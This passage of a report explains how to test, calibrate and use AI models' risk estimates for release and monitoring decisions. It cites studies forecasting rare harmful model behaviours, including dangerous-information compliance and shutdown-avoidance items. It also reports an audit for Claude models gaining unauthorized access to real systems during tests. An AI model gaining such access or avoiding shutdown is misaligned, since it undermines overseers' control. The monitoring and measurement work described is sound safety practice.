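Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 and three older or smaller models to estimate probabilities for 24 pairs of events about weather and politics. They then added and subtracted these estimates in combinations that should equal zero if the estimates are consistent. As with people's estimates, the result was close to zero when equal numbers of terms were added and subtracted, and it rose as the imbalance grew. This supports the idea that the models' estimates are pulled toward 50%, but a model that answered 50% every time would produce the same pattern.

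Repeated answers also varied most for probabilities near 50%. This would count against the original version of the random-error account, which predicts equal variation at every probability. But Zhu and Griffiths describe a version that also involves sampling, and they conclude that their data don't clearly separate the two accounts. They favour the Bayesian Sampler on theoretical grounds, because training a model to predict the next word resembles Bayesian inference.

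### Do consistent models forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy for eight models, most of them tested both with and without written reasoning. They used 242 questions from prediction platforms and 1,000 generated from news articles, and measured accuracy by the Brier score. The table shows some of the correlations between that score and their arbitrage metric. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

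| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two descriptions | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Union | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was the most informative of these, perhaps because passing it takes some understanding of how events affect each other, while a model can pass the complement check by subtracting. The individual figures are uncertain because there were so few forecasters. Stronger models may also be better at both tasks. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38.

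Later tests showed a stronger relationship. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91. Such results can help an overseer choose between models, but they don't show that the more consistent estimates from a single model are also more accurate.

A model can be perfectly coherent and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Conversely, Matta, Naphade and Zou found in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* that widely used measures of model confidence break the rules of coherence even though they appear well calibrated.

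Making estimates consistent therefore may not improve them much. Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth. In the union example, moving to the nearest coherent set lowers the total squared error whatever happens. But if there is neither a loss nor a leak, the total falls only from 0.0237 to 0.0229, and the estimate for data loss, which is the one the overseer needs, gets worse, rising from 4% to 5.67%.

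Paleka and colleagues tried such repairs on GPT-4o mini. Their program generated related questions, found the coherent probabilities that would exploit inconsistencies in the model's answers, and used those probabilities as the new forecasts. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks that the program used, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

### Estimates that obey the rules but don't make sense

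Simple checks may become less useful as models improve. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* argues that these checks catch only very bad forecasters and that frontier agents rarely fail them outright. This doesn't contradict the failures other researchers found, because the forecasting agents FutureSearch builds read dozens of web pages for each question, while those researchers used short prompts and, in some cases, older models.

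FutureSearch looks for estimates that are logically possible but imply something absurd. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. Together, these estimates imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is an 88% chance that Austria is among the targets. FutureSearch has a model review each agent's forecasts for problems like this and revise them, then measures consistency by how far the revisions move the average forecast.

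Nine agents answered the same 1,430 questions. The revisions moved the forecasts of the most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, by 0.96 percentage points per question, and those of the least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, by 2.04. These two were also the most and least accurate agents, and the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy across all nine was 0.85. The revisions improved every agent's Brier score, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the improvements were statistically significant.

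These revisions may have worked better than the ones Paleka and colleagues tried because the reviewer used common sense as well as logic. But common sense can also add knowledge that the original forecasts lacked, so the measure may partly reflect an agent's disagreement with a well-informed reviewer rather than inconsistency among the agent's own forecasts.

An overseer can do a simple version of this check with incident records. If a model gives data loss an 8% chance and data loss from an interrupted migration a 7% chance, then about 88% of losses should involve an interrupted migration. If only 10% of past losses did, and nothing about this update makes interruptions more likely, at least one of the estimates needs rechecking.

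FutureSearch also argues that forecasts are unlikely to be consistent but wrong, because each would have to look reasonable alone while their errors were coordinated. That may hold when errors are unrelated, but a single remark in a prompt can shift every estimate in a coordinated way. Suppose mentioning a hospital changes the estimates for the update as follows:

| Event | Without the hospital | With the hospital |
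|---|---|---|
| Data loss | 3% | 8% |
| No data loss | 97% | 92% |
| Data leak | 4% | 10% |
| Loss or leak | 6% | 15% |

Both columns are coherent and neither looks absurd, so an overseer who checked them one at a time would find no fault. The shift appears only when the overseer compares the answers given with and without the remark. Calculating the arbitrage profit for both versions also shows whether the remark makes the answers contradict each other. Both versions need the same list of events, because adding events can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it.

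## Checking estimates against known outcomes

To find out how accurate the model's estimates are, the overseer has to ask the model about past cases and compare its answers with what happened. Consistency checks can't show whether 3% or 8% is closer to the true risk of the file-management update.

### Brier and logarithmic scores

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between estimates and outcomes. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the average of −ln(q), where q is the stated probability of what happened. Lower is better for both. The table shows the scores for a single case.

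| Estimate | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 8% | 0.846 | 2.53 | 0.0064 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.2500 | 0.693 |

If an AI system estimates a 1% risk of data loss and the loss then happens, the Brier score is 0.980. An estimate of 0.1% would have scored only slightly worse, at 0.998. The logarithmic score penalizes the lower estimate much more, and it is infinite for an estimate of 0%. Anyone using it therefore has to replace answers of 0% with a small number chosen in advance. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses one in a million, which limits the penalty to 13.8.

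Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. If the true risk is 3%, an estimate of 8% raises the expected Brier score by 0.0025, the same as an estimate of 55% when the true risk is 50%. The expected logarithmic score rises by 0.022 in the first case and 0.005 in the second, which better reflects how much evidence it would take to move from the true risk to each estimate.

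A bad score on one case is weak evidence of a bad estimator, because events with a true risk of 1% sometimes happen. If every update has a 3% risk, someone who always answers 3% will typically need about 190 updates to beat someone who always answers 8% by two standard errors on the Brier score.

### How well calibrated are frontier models?

Recent tests have found large errors in both directions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to resolve them. For the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved 9 (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering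 50% every time.

The estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures. In 71% of pairs of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, the resolved one had the higher estimate. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures with estimates of at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70.

Some of the overconfidence probably comes from how the list was made. A model that keeps only problems it rates above 50% will keep many that it has overrated. Conversely, if a release gate passes only updates with estimates below 5%, a disproportionate number of the released updates will be riskier than the model estimated.

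Frontier models erred in the other direction on scientific hypotheses. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that their probabilities were too low on average when the evidence supported about half of the hypotheses. Telling the models to start from a prior of 50% improved calibration modestly but made them worse at distinguishing supported hypotheses from unsupported ones.

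Forecasting systems built on these models do much better. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on extrapolation.

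Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the questions can be answered from sports databases or climate records, whereas its clients bring new problems with little data. Many benchmark prompts also include a prediction market's current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had reliably beaten the price it was given. The questions on which these systems do best resemble a routine update with a long record of similar cases, not a new kind of failure.

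*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four frontier agents made similar predictions but differed sharply in calibration. In a 2025 study by Nel, cited in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, frontier models were overconfident on 300 prediction-market questions and mostly scored worse than the base rate. An overseer therefore has to check whether a new model is too confident or too cautious.

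### Do better prompts make forecasts more accurate?

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 100 forecasting questions, using a plain prompt and 37 alternatives. Average Brier scores were about 0.21 (lower is better). In the main analysis, no alternative was significantly better than the plain prompt. Asking the model to begin with the historical frequency of similar events lowered the score by 0.011, and asking in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur lowered it by 0.014. Both improvements were significant only in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and models.

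Two prompts clearly made the forecasts worse. Asking for Bayesian reasoning raised the score by 0.030 (higher is worse), and asking the model to propose several answers and select the best raised it by 0.033. The Bayesian prompt also made the forecasts more extreme. They were an average of 19.9 points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt. The models had to invent their own figures here, so this doesn't contradict the advice to ask for a short calculation when the prompt supplies the figures.

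A second experiment combined the more promising prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt reliably helped, and an elaborate one written by superforecasters raised the score by 0.023.

The models are old, and because the average forecast was about 45%, the results may not hold for rare harms. The base-rate prompts asked models to recall a frequency, whereas the overseer in the running example supplies one. Giving a model more information can help far more than rephrasing the question. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), letting the model search for news lowered its Brier score on market questions from 0.116 to 0.085.

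The prompts produced different estimates even though their accuracy was similar. The average forecast ranged from 42.7% to 47.9% across prompts. A prompt can also improve some estimates and worsen others without changing the average score, and those individual changes matter for a decision about one update.

### What expert elicitation offers

Risk analysts faced the same problem with human experts long before language models existed. They often need probabilities for events that nobody can observe in time, so they developed procedures for questioning experts and checking their answers.

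Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* in 1991, uses seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values will fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. With N seed questions, observed shares sᵢ and expected shares pᵢ, the analyst calculates

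2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The expert's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, taken from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten seed questions, an expert scores 0.83 if one true value falls below the range, four fall in each middle part and one falls above. Counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 give a score of 0.10, and counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 give 0.002. The analyst weights each expert by the product of this score and another that rewards narrow ranges, but gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off.

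The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) focuses on how experts revise their estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used it with nine cybersecurity experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each expert privately gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and privately gave final estimates.

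In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator asks experts for the plausible limits of a quantity before any central value, because an expert who names a best guess first may anchor on it and choose limits that are too close to it. The experts write down their own judgments before they hear anyone else's. The group then agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion.

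The overseer can use several of these steps with a model, such as asking seed questions, starting a new session for each estimate and requiring written reasons. The overseer can also easily ask for the limits first, but the effect of this on models needs testing, since Jhang found that a fixed template for revising an estimate helped one model and harmed another.

Combining answers from repeated runs of one model tends to remove less error than combining answers from human experts. Human experts have different training and experience, so some of their errors cancel out. Repeated runs of one model share the same training and tend to repeat the same errors, even if each run plays a different expert.

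In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) compared estimates from panels of five simulated experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panelists saw a summary of each other's arguments, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. The discussion made each panel look more certain but left most of the disagreement between models. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that differences between models, and the spread of estimates before discussion, are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

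### Scoring each wording as a separate expert

An overseer can score two wordings as if they were independent experts, although they are not. The overseer asks the same seed questions in each wording, runs each question several times, averages the estimates, and scores each wording on those averages.

Suppose the company has records of 500 past updates, of which 15 lost data. Of the 500, 106 rewrote the deletion routine, and 9 of those 106 lost data. The observed risk was therefore 8.5% for updates that rewrote the routine and 1.5% for the rest. The estimates below are invented.

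| Wording | Estimate, routine rewritten | Estimate, other updates | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8% | 2% | 0.0283 | 0.124 |
| Shorter sentences | 20% | 5% | 0.0321 | 0.148 |
| Facts as a list | 3% | 3% | 0.0291 | 0.135 |

The wording with shorter sentences scored worst because it produced estimates that were much too high. But its estimates separated risky updates from routine ones, and the list's didn't. An overseer can correct for estimates that are too high, but not for estimates that fail to distinguish risky updates from routine ones.

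The record is also too short to rank all three wordings. The Brier scores of the reference wording and the list differ by 0.0008, with a standard error of 0.0006. The reference and the shorter sentences differ by about 0.004, with a standard error of 0.0014, which is probably a real difference. With so few losses, weights like Cooke's would partly reflect luck. It is safer to drop a wording that is clearly worse, average the others equally, and then check the result on updates that weren't used to make the choice.

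Seed questions work only if the model can't look up the answers. *AIA Forecaster* estimates that about 1.65% of its search results contained information from after the forecast date, although the system was supposed to exclude it. An agent with access to the company's incident log could look up the outcome for every question. The seed questions should also include updates that the model rates as risky. If the company's gate has already held those updates back, there are no outcomes to check, and the score covers only the low estimates.

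### Recalibration

If estimates are wrong in a regular way, the overseer can correct them on the log-odds scale:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

Statisticians call this logistic recalibration or Platt scaling. The intercept a moves all the estimates up or down, and the slope b stretches or compresses them. Well-calibrated estimates have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A fitted slope below 1 means the estimates were too extreme, and one above 1 means they were too moderate. As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps the cases in the same order.

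For the shorter sentences, the best fit to the 500 updates is a = −0.78 and b = 1.15. This changes estimates of 20% and 5% to 8.5% and 1.5%, which match the record. A new estimate of 10% would become 3.5%. But the slope, b, has a standard error of about 0.35, so there is no good evidence that it differs from 1. Fixing b at 1 and fitting only the intercept gives a = −1.10, which changes 20% and 5% to 7.7% and 1.7%. This simpler correction is the better choice because the record contains only 15 losses.

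*AIA Forecaster* found that models' forecasts tended to stay too close to 50%, and that corrections of this kind dealt with the problem more reliably than simple prompt changes. But a correction that works in one system can make forecasts worse in another. When *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a fixed slope of √3, which earlier work had used, the Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542, and estimates for events and their opposites became less consistent. That slope would be dangerous for rare harms because, without an intercept, it turns an estimate of 8% into 1.4%, and the company would release an update that should wait.

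Corrections often fail when the subject changes. Afrin and Shihab asked models for the probability that an answer was correct, in eight subjects that included mathematics, reading and programming. They fitted corrections in one subject and applied them in another, across 1,176 combinations of model, subject pair and source of answers. Corrections of the kind described above did harm in 34% of transfers. A slope-only correction fitted on 16 cases from the new subject did harm in 9%. Most of the models were small, but Afrin and Shihab also prove that, for any model, no method can guarantee good calibration in a new subject without either assumptions about that subject or some outcomes from it.

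Sixteen cases won't be enough for a rare harm. If 3% of updates lose data, there is a 61% chance that 16 updates will include no losses. *Pinocchio* (2026) used about 100 cases from each new subject to correct confidence scores, which reduced the average gap between stated and observed frequencies from 0.271 to 0.050. The scores were worse at ranking cases in unfamiliar subjects, and the correction couldn't fix that.

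A correction also applies only to the model it was fitted to. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which extracted facts from police crash reports, found a fitted slope of 1.63 for the decision model Jev and 2.55 for a frontier model given the same reports.

Changing the wording can cause the same problem. In the invented example, estimates made with the reference wording need almost no correction. Applying the intercept of −1.10 from the shorter sentences to them would turn an accurate estimate of 8% into 2.8%, and the update would go out. The overseer should therefore store each correction with the model version, subject and full wording it was fitted on, and fit a new one when any of them changes.

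### When there are too few incidents to count

Suppose 300 comparable updates have gone out without a single loss. The risk could still be about 1%. If each update had a risk p, the chance of no losses would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, and setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If n updates have passed without an incident, the upper limit on the risk per update is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk above 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 updates without an incident. The calculation assumes that the updates are independent and that the next one is similar to them.

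A base rate calculated from only a few incidents is also uncertain. With 3 losses in 100 updates, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, which includes the 5% threshold. If a model repeats the 3% figure from its prompt, its estimate is no more reliable than the 100-update record behind it.

Seed questions can't show whether a model's estimates of rare failures are accurate. Checking its estimates of 0.1% would take thousands of cases, and a model can score well on common failures and still estimate rare ones badly.

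### Extrapolating from measured behavior

If the rare harm is something an AI agent might do, the overseer can measure the agent's behavior instead of asking for an estimate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this when no test has produced an alarming failure.

An agent may refuse the same request 99 times and comply once, so a single run would usually miss the problem. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate a probability p of the bad behavior for each request, either by running it many times or by using the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful response. They take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and fit a straight line to their values of −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of how rare such requests are. They then extend the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

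Suppose that in 1,000 test requests, one in a hundred has at least a 1% chance of making the file agent delete a backup, and one in a thousand has at least a 3.2% chance. If p is the chance of deletion, −ln p falls by a quarter between those two points, from 4.61 to 3.45. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst request in 10,000 will have about a 7.5% chance, and the worst in 100,000 about 14%.

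Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. For multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the average error was 5 percentage points.

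Small probabilities also add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a deletion, the chance of at least one deletion is 63%.

A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a release decision. The method also assumes that real requests will resemble the test requests. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when they differ, for example because attackers adapt or customers find new uses for the agent. They tested only models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, and increases in scale of up to a thousandfold. Still, the forecast is based on what the agent did, so models' tendency to describe themselves too favorably can't affect it. The method doesn't apply to harms the agent didn't cause, such as those from a faulty disk.

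### Models in place of risk experts

Some risks have no record of outcomes and no behavior to test, so analysts have traditionally asked experts about them. Experts are scarce and expensive. Murray and colleagues approached 43 to recruit 9, and needed 50 estimates from each for a single attack scenario. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) therefore discussed replacing or supplementing human experts with simulated ones, in a structured process like those used with people.

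Murray and colleagues compared their human experts' estimates with those of five simulated experts, all personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scenario was a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business by criminals with access to AI. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower.

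Such gaps compound because the model calculates total risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. If three of these are each half of what they should be, the total is an eighth of what it should be. For some levels of AI capability, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges, and sometimes predicted less extra risk from a more capable AI system than from a less capable one. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

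Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated experts on quantities with known answers. Panels of these experts predicted how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 12 to 20 points for a simple average of the other agents' results. The estimates became much worse when the prompt omitted the agents' names, so they depended on the models' prior information about those agents. The panelists' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

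Where the truth was unknown, Lorenz and Fritz compared the panels with human experts. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two groups of experts had estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with AI help. The two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first group's by only 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. Because the experts disagreed this much, a model's closeness to one group is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate.

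The models' estimates differed most from the experts' on distant or open-ended questions. The models' median estimate for sea level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the experts' 120.

One disagreement came from the wording of the question. Panelists in the ransomware study had to estimate how much victims would pay, and their briefing listed a 30% chance of payment and an average payment of $550,000 when victims did pay. Four of the five panelists on each model multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount paid when a victim pays. Lorenz and Fritz found the misunderstanding by reading the panelists' reasoning. When they stated the condition explicitly, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the experts' median at every level of AI capability. Averaging the five panelists' estimates would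 not have revealed the problem, because most of them had misread the question in the same way.

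## Using the estimates to decide on deployment and monitoring

The company still has to decide whether to release the file-management update. The model estimates the risk of data loss at 3% with one wording and 8% with another, and the 5% threshold lies between them. Suppose the company's record of past updates is too short to show which wording produces more accurate estimates.

### A procedure for one decision

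The overseer should settle most of the procedure before asking for an estimate:

1. Fix the threshold, the set of equivalent wordings, the number of runs, and a default decision in case the estimates conflict.
2. Ask for the probability in every wording, in new sessions that leave out the stakes, and average the runs of each wording.
3. If all the wordings give estimates on the same side of the threshold, decide accordingly.
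4. If the estimates fall on both sides, look for other evidence, provided it costs less than it is worth.
5. If there is no such evidence, apply the default.

The context effect is about as large in log-odds when the two estimates are 1.5% and 4% as when they are 3% and 8%. But 1.5% and 4% are both below the threshold, so the overseer can release the update without working out which wording is better. Both estimates could still be too low, because equivalent wordings can share an error.

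### What more evidence is worth

If the true risk is 3%, holding the update has an expected cost of 9.7 and releasing it 5.7, so holding costs 4.0 more. If the true risk is 8%, releasing costs 6.0 more than holding. Let w be the chance that 8% is the right figure. The expected cost of choosing wrongly is then

- 4.0 × (1 − w) if the company holds the update
- 6.0 × w if it releases the update

The two are equal when w is 0.4. An overseer who considers the estimates equally likely to be right should therefore hold the update, with an expected loss of 2.0 because holding it might be a mistake. Learning for certain which estimate is right would remove that loss, so it would be worth 2.0. A check that identifies the right estimate 80% of the time would be worth 1.0. For any value of w, settling the question is worth at most 2.4.

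Evidence about the update itself can be worth much more. Suppose engineers can rehearse the update on a copy of the files, and the rehearsal exposes 80% of the updates that would lose data and never raises a false alarm. The company would hold the update without a rehearsal, at an expected cost of 9.45. If it could run one, it would hold the update only when the rehearsal failed. The probability that the update would lose data and the rehearsal would miss the fault is 5.5% × 20%, or 1.1%, which gives an expected cost of 2.1. The rehearsal is therefore worth about 7.4.

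A successful rehearsal, with a likelihood ratio of 0.2, also resolves the conflict between the wordings by lowering the 3% estimate to 0.6% and the 8% estimate to 1.7%, so that both now support release. A finding with a likelihood ratio below about 0.6 would bring both estimates under the threshold, and one above about 1.7 would bring both over it. An overseer can use those figures to judge in advance whether a proposed test could settle the release decision.

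### The average, the highest estimate or a default

When no more evidence is available, the overseer can act on the average of the two estimates, but the decision may depend on how they calculate it. The average of 3% and 8% is 5.5% if they average probabilities and 4.9% if they average log-odds, so the company would hold the update under the first method and release it under the second. Averaging probabilities makes sense if either estimate might be the true risk, because expected loss depends on that average, while averaging log-odds makes sense if both are noisy estimates of a single true risk. The company should choose a method in advance, although a mistake this close to the threshold matters little if the average is about right.

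Acting on the highest estimate sounds safer. The table compares these rules. It assumes that estimates from equivalent wordings have a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds, that variation between repeats of the same wording has averaged out, and that the wordings share no error.

| Rule | Holds an update with a 3% risk | Releases an update with an 8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| One wording | 9% | 10% |
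| Average of five wordings (log-odds) | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Highest of five wordings | 38% | Almost never |
| Highest of ten wordings | 62% | Almost never |

Acting on the highest estimate becomes a stricter rule as the overseer tests more wordings, so it penalizes careful testing. Holding the update whenever the wordings disagree has the same problem, because any single estimate above the threshold is enough to hold it. With many wordings, a better rule is to call a case undecided when the 95% interval around the average estimate includes the threshold. Under the same assumptions, this rule with five wordings would leave 16% of the 3% updates and 20% of the 8% updates undecided.

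Using the highest estimate offers some protection if the wordings share an error. If every wording understates the risk by 0.53, an update with a true risk of 8% appears to have a risk of just under 5%. Overseers would release it 57% of the time if they acted on the average of five wordings, and 4% of the time if they acted on the highest. A lower threshold provides the same kind of protection without depending on the number of wordings. Allowing for an error of 0.53 lowers the threshold to 3%, but overseers would then hold about half of the updates whose true risk is 3%.

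The default for undecided cases should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Here, holding is the better default if the 8% estimate has more than a 40% chance of being right. The company could instead use the base rate, which would mean releasing. Whichever default it chooses, someone who wants a release to go ahead shouldn't be able to change the default just beforehand.

### Giving an unreliable estimate less weight

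The overseer can discount the 8% estimate instead of accepting or ignoring it. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a study of financial advice, illustrates the method. Advisers rely heavily on one question about how much risk a client is willing to take. The study used a US survey that asked the same 3,712 people this question in 2007 and 2009, and 41% gave a different answer the second time. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.47.

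The researchers then asked seven models for advice on 800 of these households, changing only the answer about risk. This moved the recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Between two runs of the same prompt, the share differed by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

Classical test theory, the statistics of measurement error, indicates how far the advice should move. If x is the client's answer and m is the answer that the client's age, income and other facts predict, the best linear estimate of the client's real attitude is

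m + λ × (x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, 0.47, and R² is the share of the variance in answers that the other facts explain, 0.21. That makes λ 0.26/0.79, or 0.33, so the estimated attitude should move only a third as far as the answer. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as this rule allows. The comparison assumes that the 2009 answers reflect no real change in attitude, although the financial crisis happened between the two surveys. If the reliability were 0.8, the advice would still have moved 1.1 to 1.5 times as far as it should.

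The model's estimate is the unreliable input to a release decision. The overseer can apply the formula in log-odds, using the base rate of 3% as m, if the model's estimates for comparable updates are assumed to centre on that rate. If no other facts predict the estimate, λ equals its reliability. A reliability of 0.72 turns an estimate of 8% into 6.1%, so the overseer still holds the update back. A reliability of 0.39, as in the example of the company that tests only routine updates, turns it into 4.4%, and the overseer can release the update. These reliabilities measure only whether the estimate stays stable when the wording changes. Once there are enough outcomes to fit a recalibration slope, the overseer should use the slope instead of the reliability, because the slope also reflects accuracy.

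The discount should be applied in software rather than through the prompt. When Bakshi and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the answers were unreliable, GPT-6.1 Sol barely responded, while other models gave more weight to the client's age. Clients who had refused all financial risk were advised to put 22% in stocks instead of 4%. Telling a model that its estimates are unreliable could similarly make it tone down a well-founded warning.

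Even a correct discount treats mistakes and real information alike. In a scripted test, the researchers changed each client's answer by one level. Some clients then said they had picked the wrong option, and others said the change was deliberate. The warning in the prompt roughly halved the response to both kinds of change. Asking the client one clarifying question cut the response to a mistaken answer from 33.5 points to 1.9 and fully preserved the response to a deliberate change. Real clients are less clear than scripted ones, but an overseer can do something similar by checking what the higher estimate is based on. If the model cites the rewritten deletion routine and the rewrite appears in the change log, shrinking the estimate toward the general base rate would discard good evidence.

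### Alerts at a fixed threshold

A monitor applies the same threshold to many cases, so a context effect changes the number of alerts as well as individual decisions. Suppose a model gives well-calibrated risk estimates for 10,000 actions by the file-management agent.

| Stated risk | Actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 |
| 2% | 700 | 14 |
| 4% | 200 | 8 |
| 10% | 80 | 8 |
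| 40% | 20 | 8 |

Someone now edits the prompt, and every estimate shifts by 1.03 in log-odds, the difference between 3% and 8%. The alert threshold stays at 5%.

| Shift in log-odds | Alerts | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.03 | 20 | 8 | 39 |
| None | 100 | 16 | 31 |
| +1.03 | 1,000 | 38 | 9 |

The upward shift multiplies the alerts by ten. It catches 22 more harmful actions but also interrupts 878 more harmless ones. If a needless interruption counts as a loss of 10 and a missed harm as a loss of 190, as in the release decision, the extra alerts prevent 4,180 in losses from missed harm and add 8,780 from interruptions. The downward shift prevents 720 in losses from interruptions and adds 1,520 from missed harm. If reviewing an action is much less of a burden than holding a release, the company should deliberately choose a lower threshold instead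 of getting the same effect by accident from the upward shift.

A constant shift doesn't change the order of the estimates, so a monitor that sends the 100 highest-rated actions to a reviewer would pick the same 100 in all three cases. However, it would send 100 actions every day, whether the agent did nothing dangerous or a great deal. A shift that affects only some actions can also change the ranking. If a hospital's name appears in one file path and adds 1.03 to the log-odds, an action rated at 4% risk rises to 10.5% and overtakes one rated at 10%.

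Monitoring for very rare harms requires an extremely low rate of false alarms. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. A reviewer that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts would have raised about 9,200 false alarms. An earlier search had missed one of the four incidents because it left out some transcripts with internet access, a problem that changing a threshold can't fix.

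### Detecting drift

When the number of alerts changes, either the agent or the monitor may have changed. To tell which, the overseer can store a set of past actions and run them through the monitor every week with the same prompt. If alerts double but the estimates for the stored actions stay the same, the agent is probably doing something different. If those estimates have risen too, the monitor has changed.

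Fifty stored actions are enough to detect a fairly small drift. If the weekly changes in single actions' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the average change has a standard error of 0.07. A drift of 0.2, which would raise an estimate of 5% to 6%, would be almost three standard errors. The stored set should include plenty of actions near the threshold, where a small drift changes the decision.

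Before replacing the model behind the monitor, the company should run the old and new versions on the same stored actions. If every estimate rises by 1.03 in log-odds, moving the threshold from 5% to about 13% restores the old alerts. If the new version ranks the actions differently, no threshold will restore them. The new estimates may also be more accurate, and a test that only measures change would flag that improvement as drift. Stable estimates can be inaccurate too, so the company needs to know the outcomes of some stored actions to check the estimates against.

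### What happens to an estimate inside an organization

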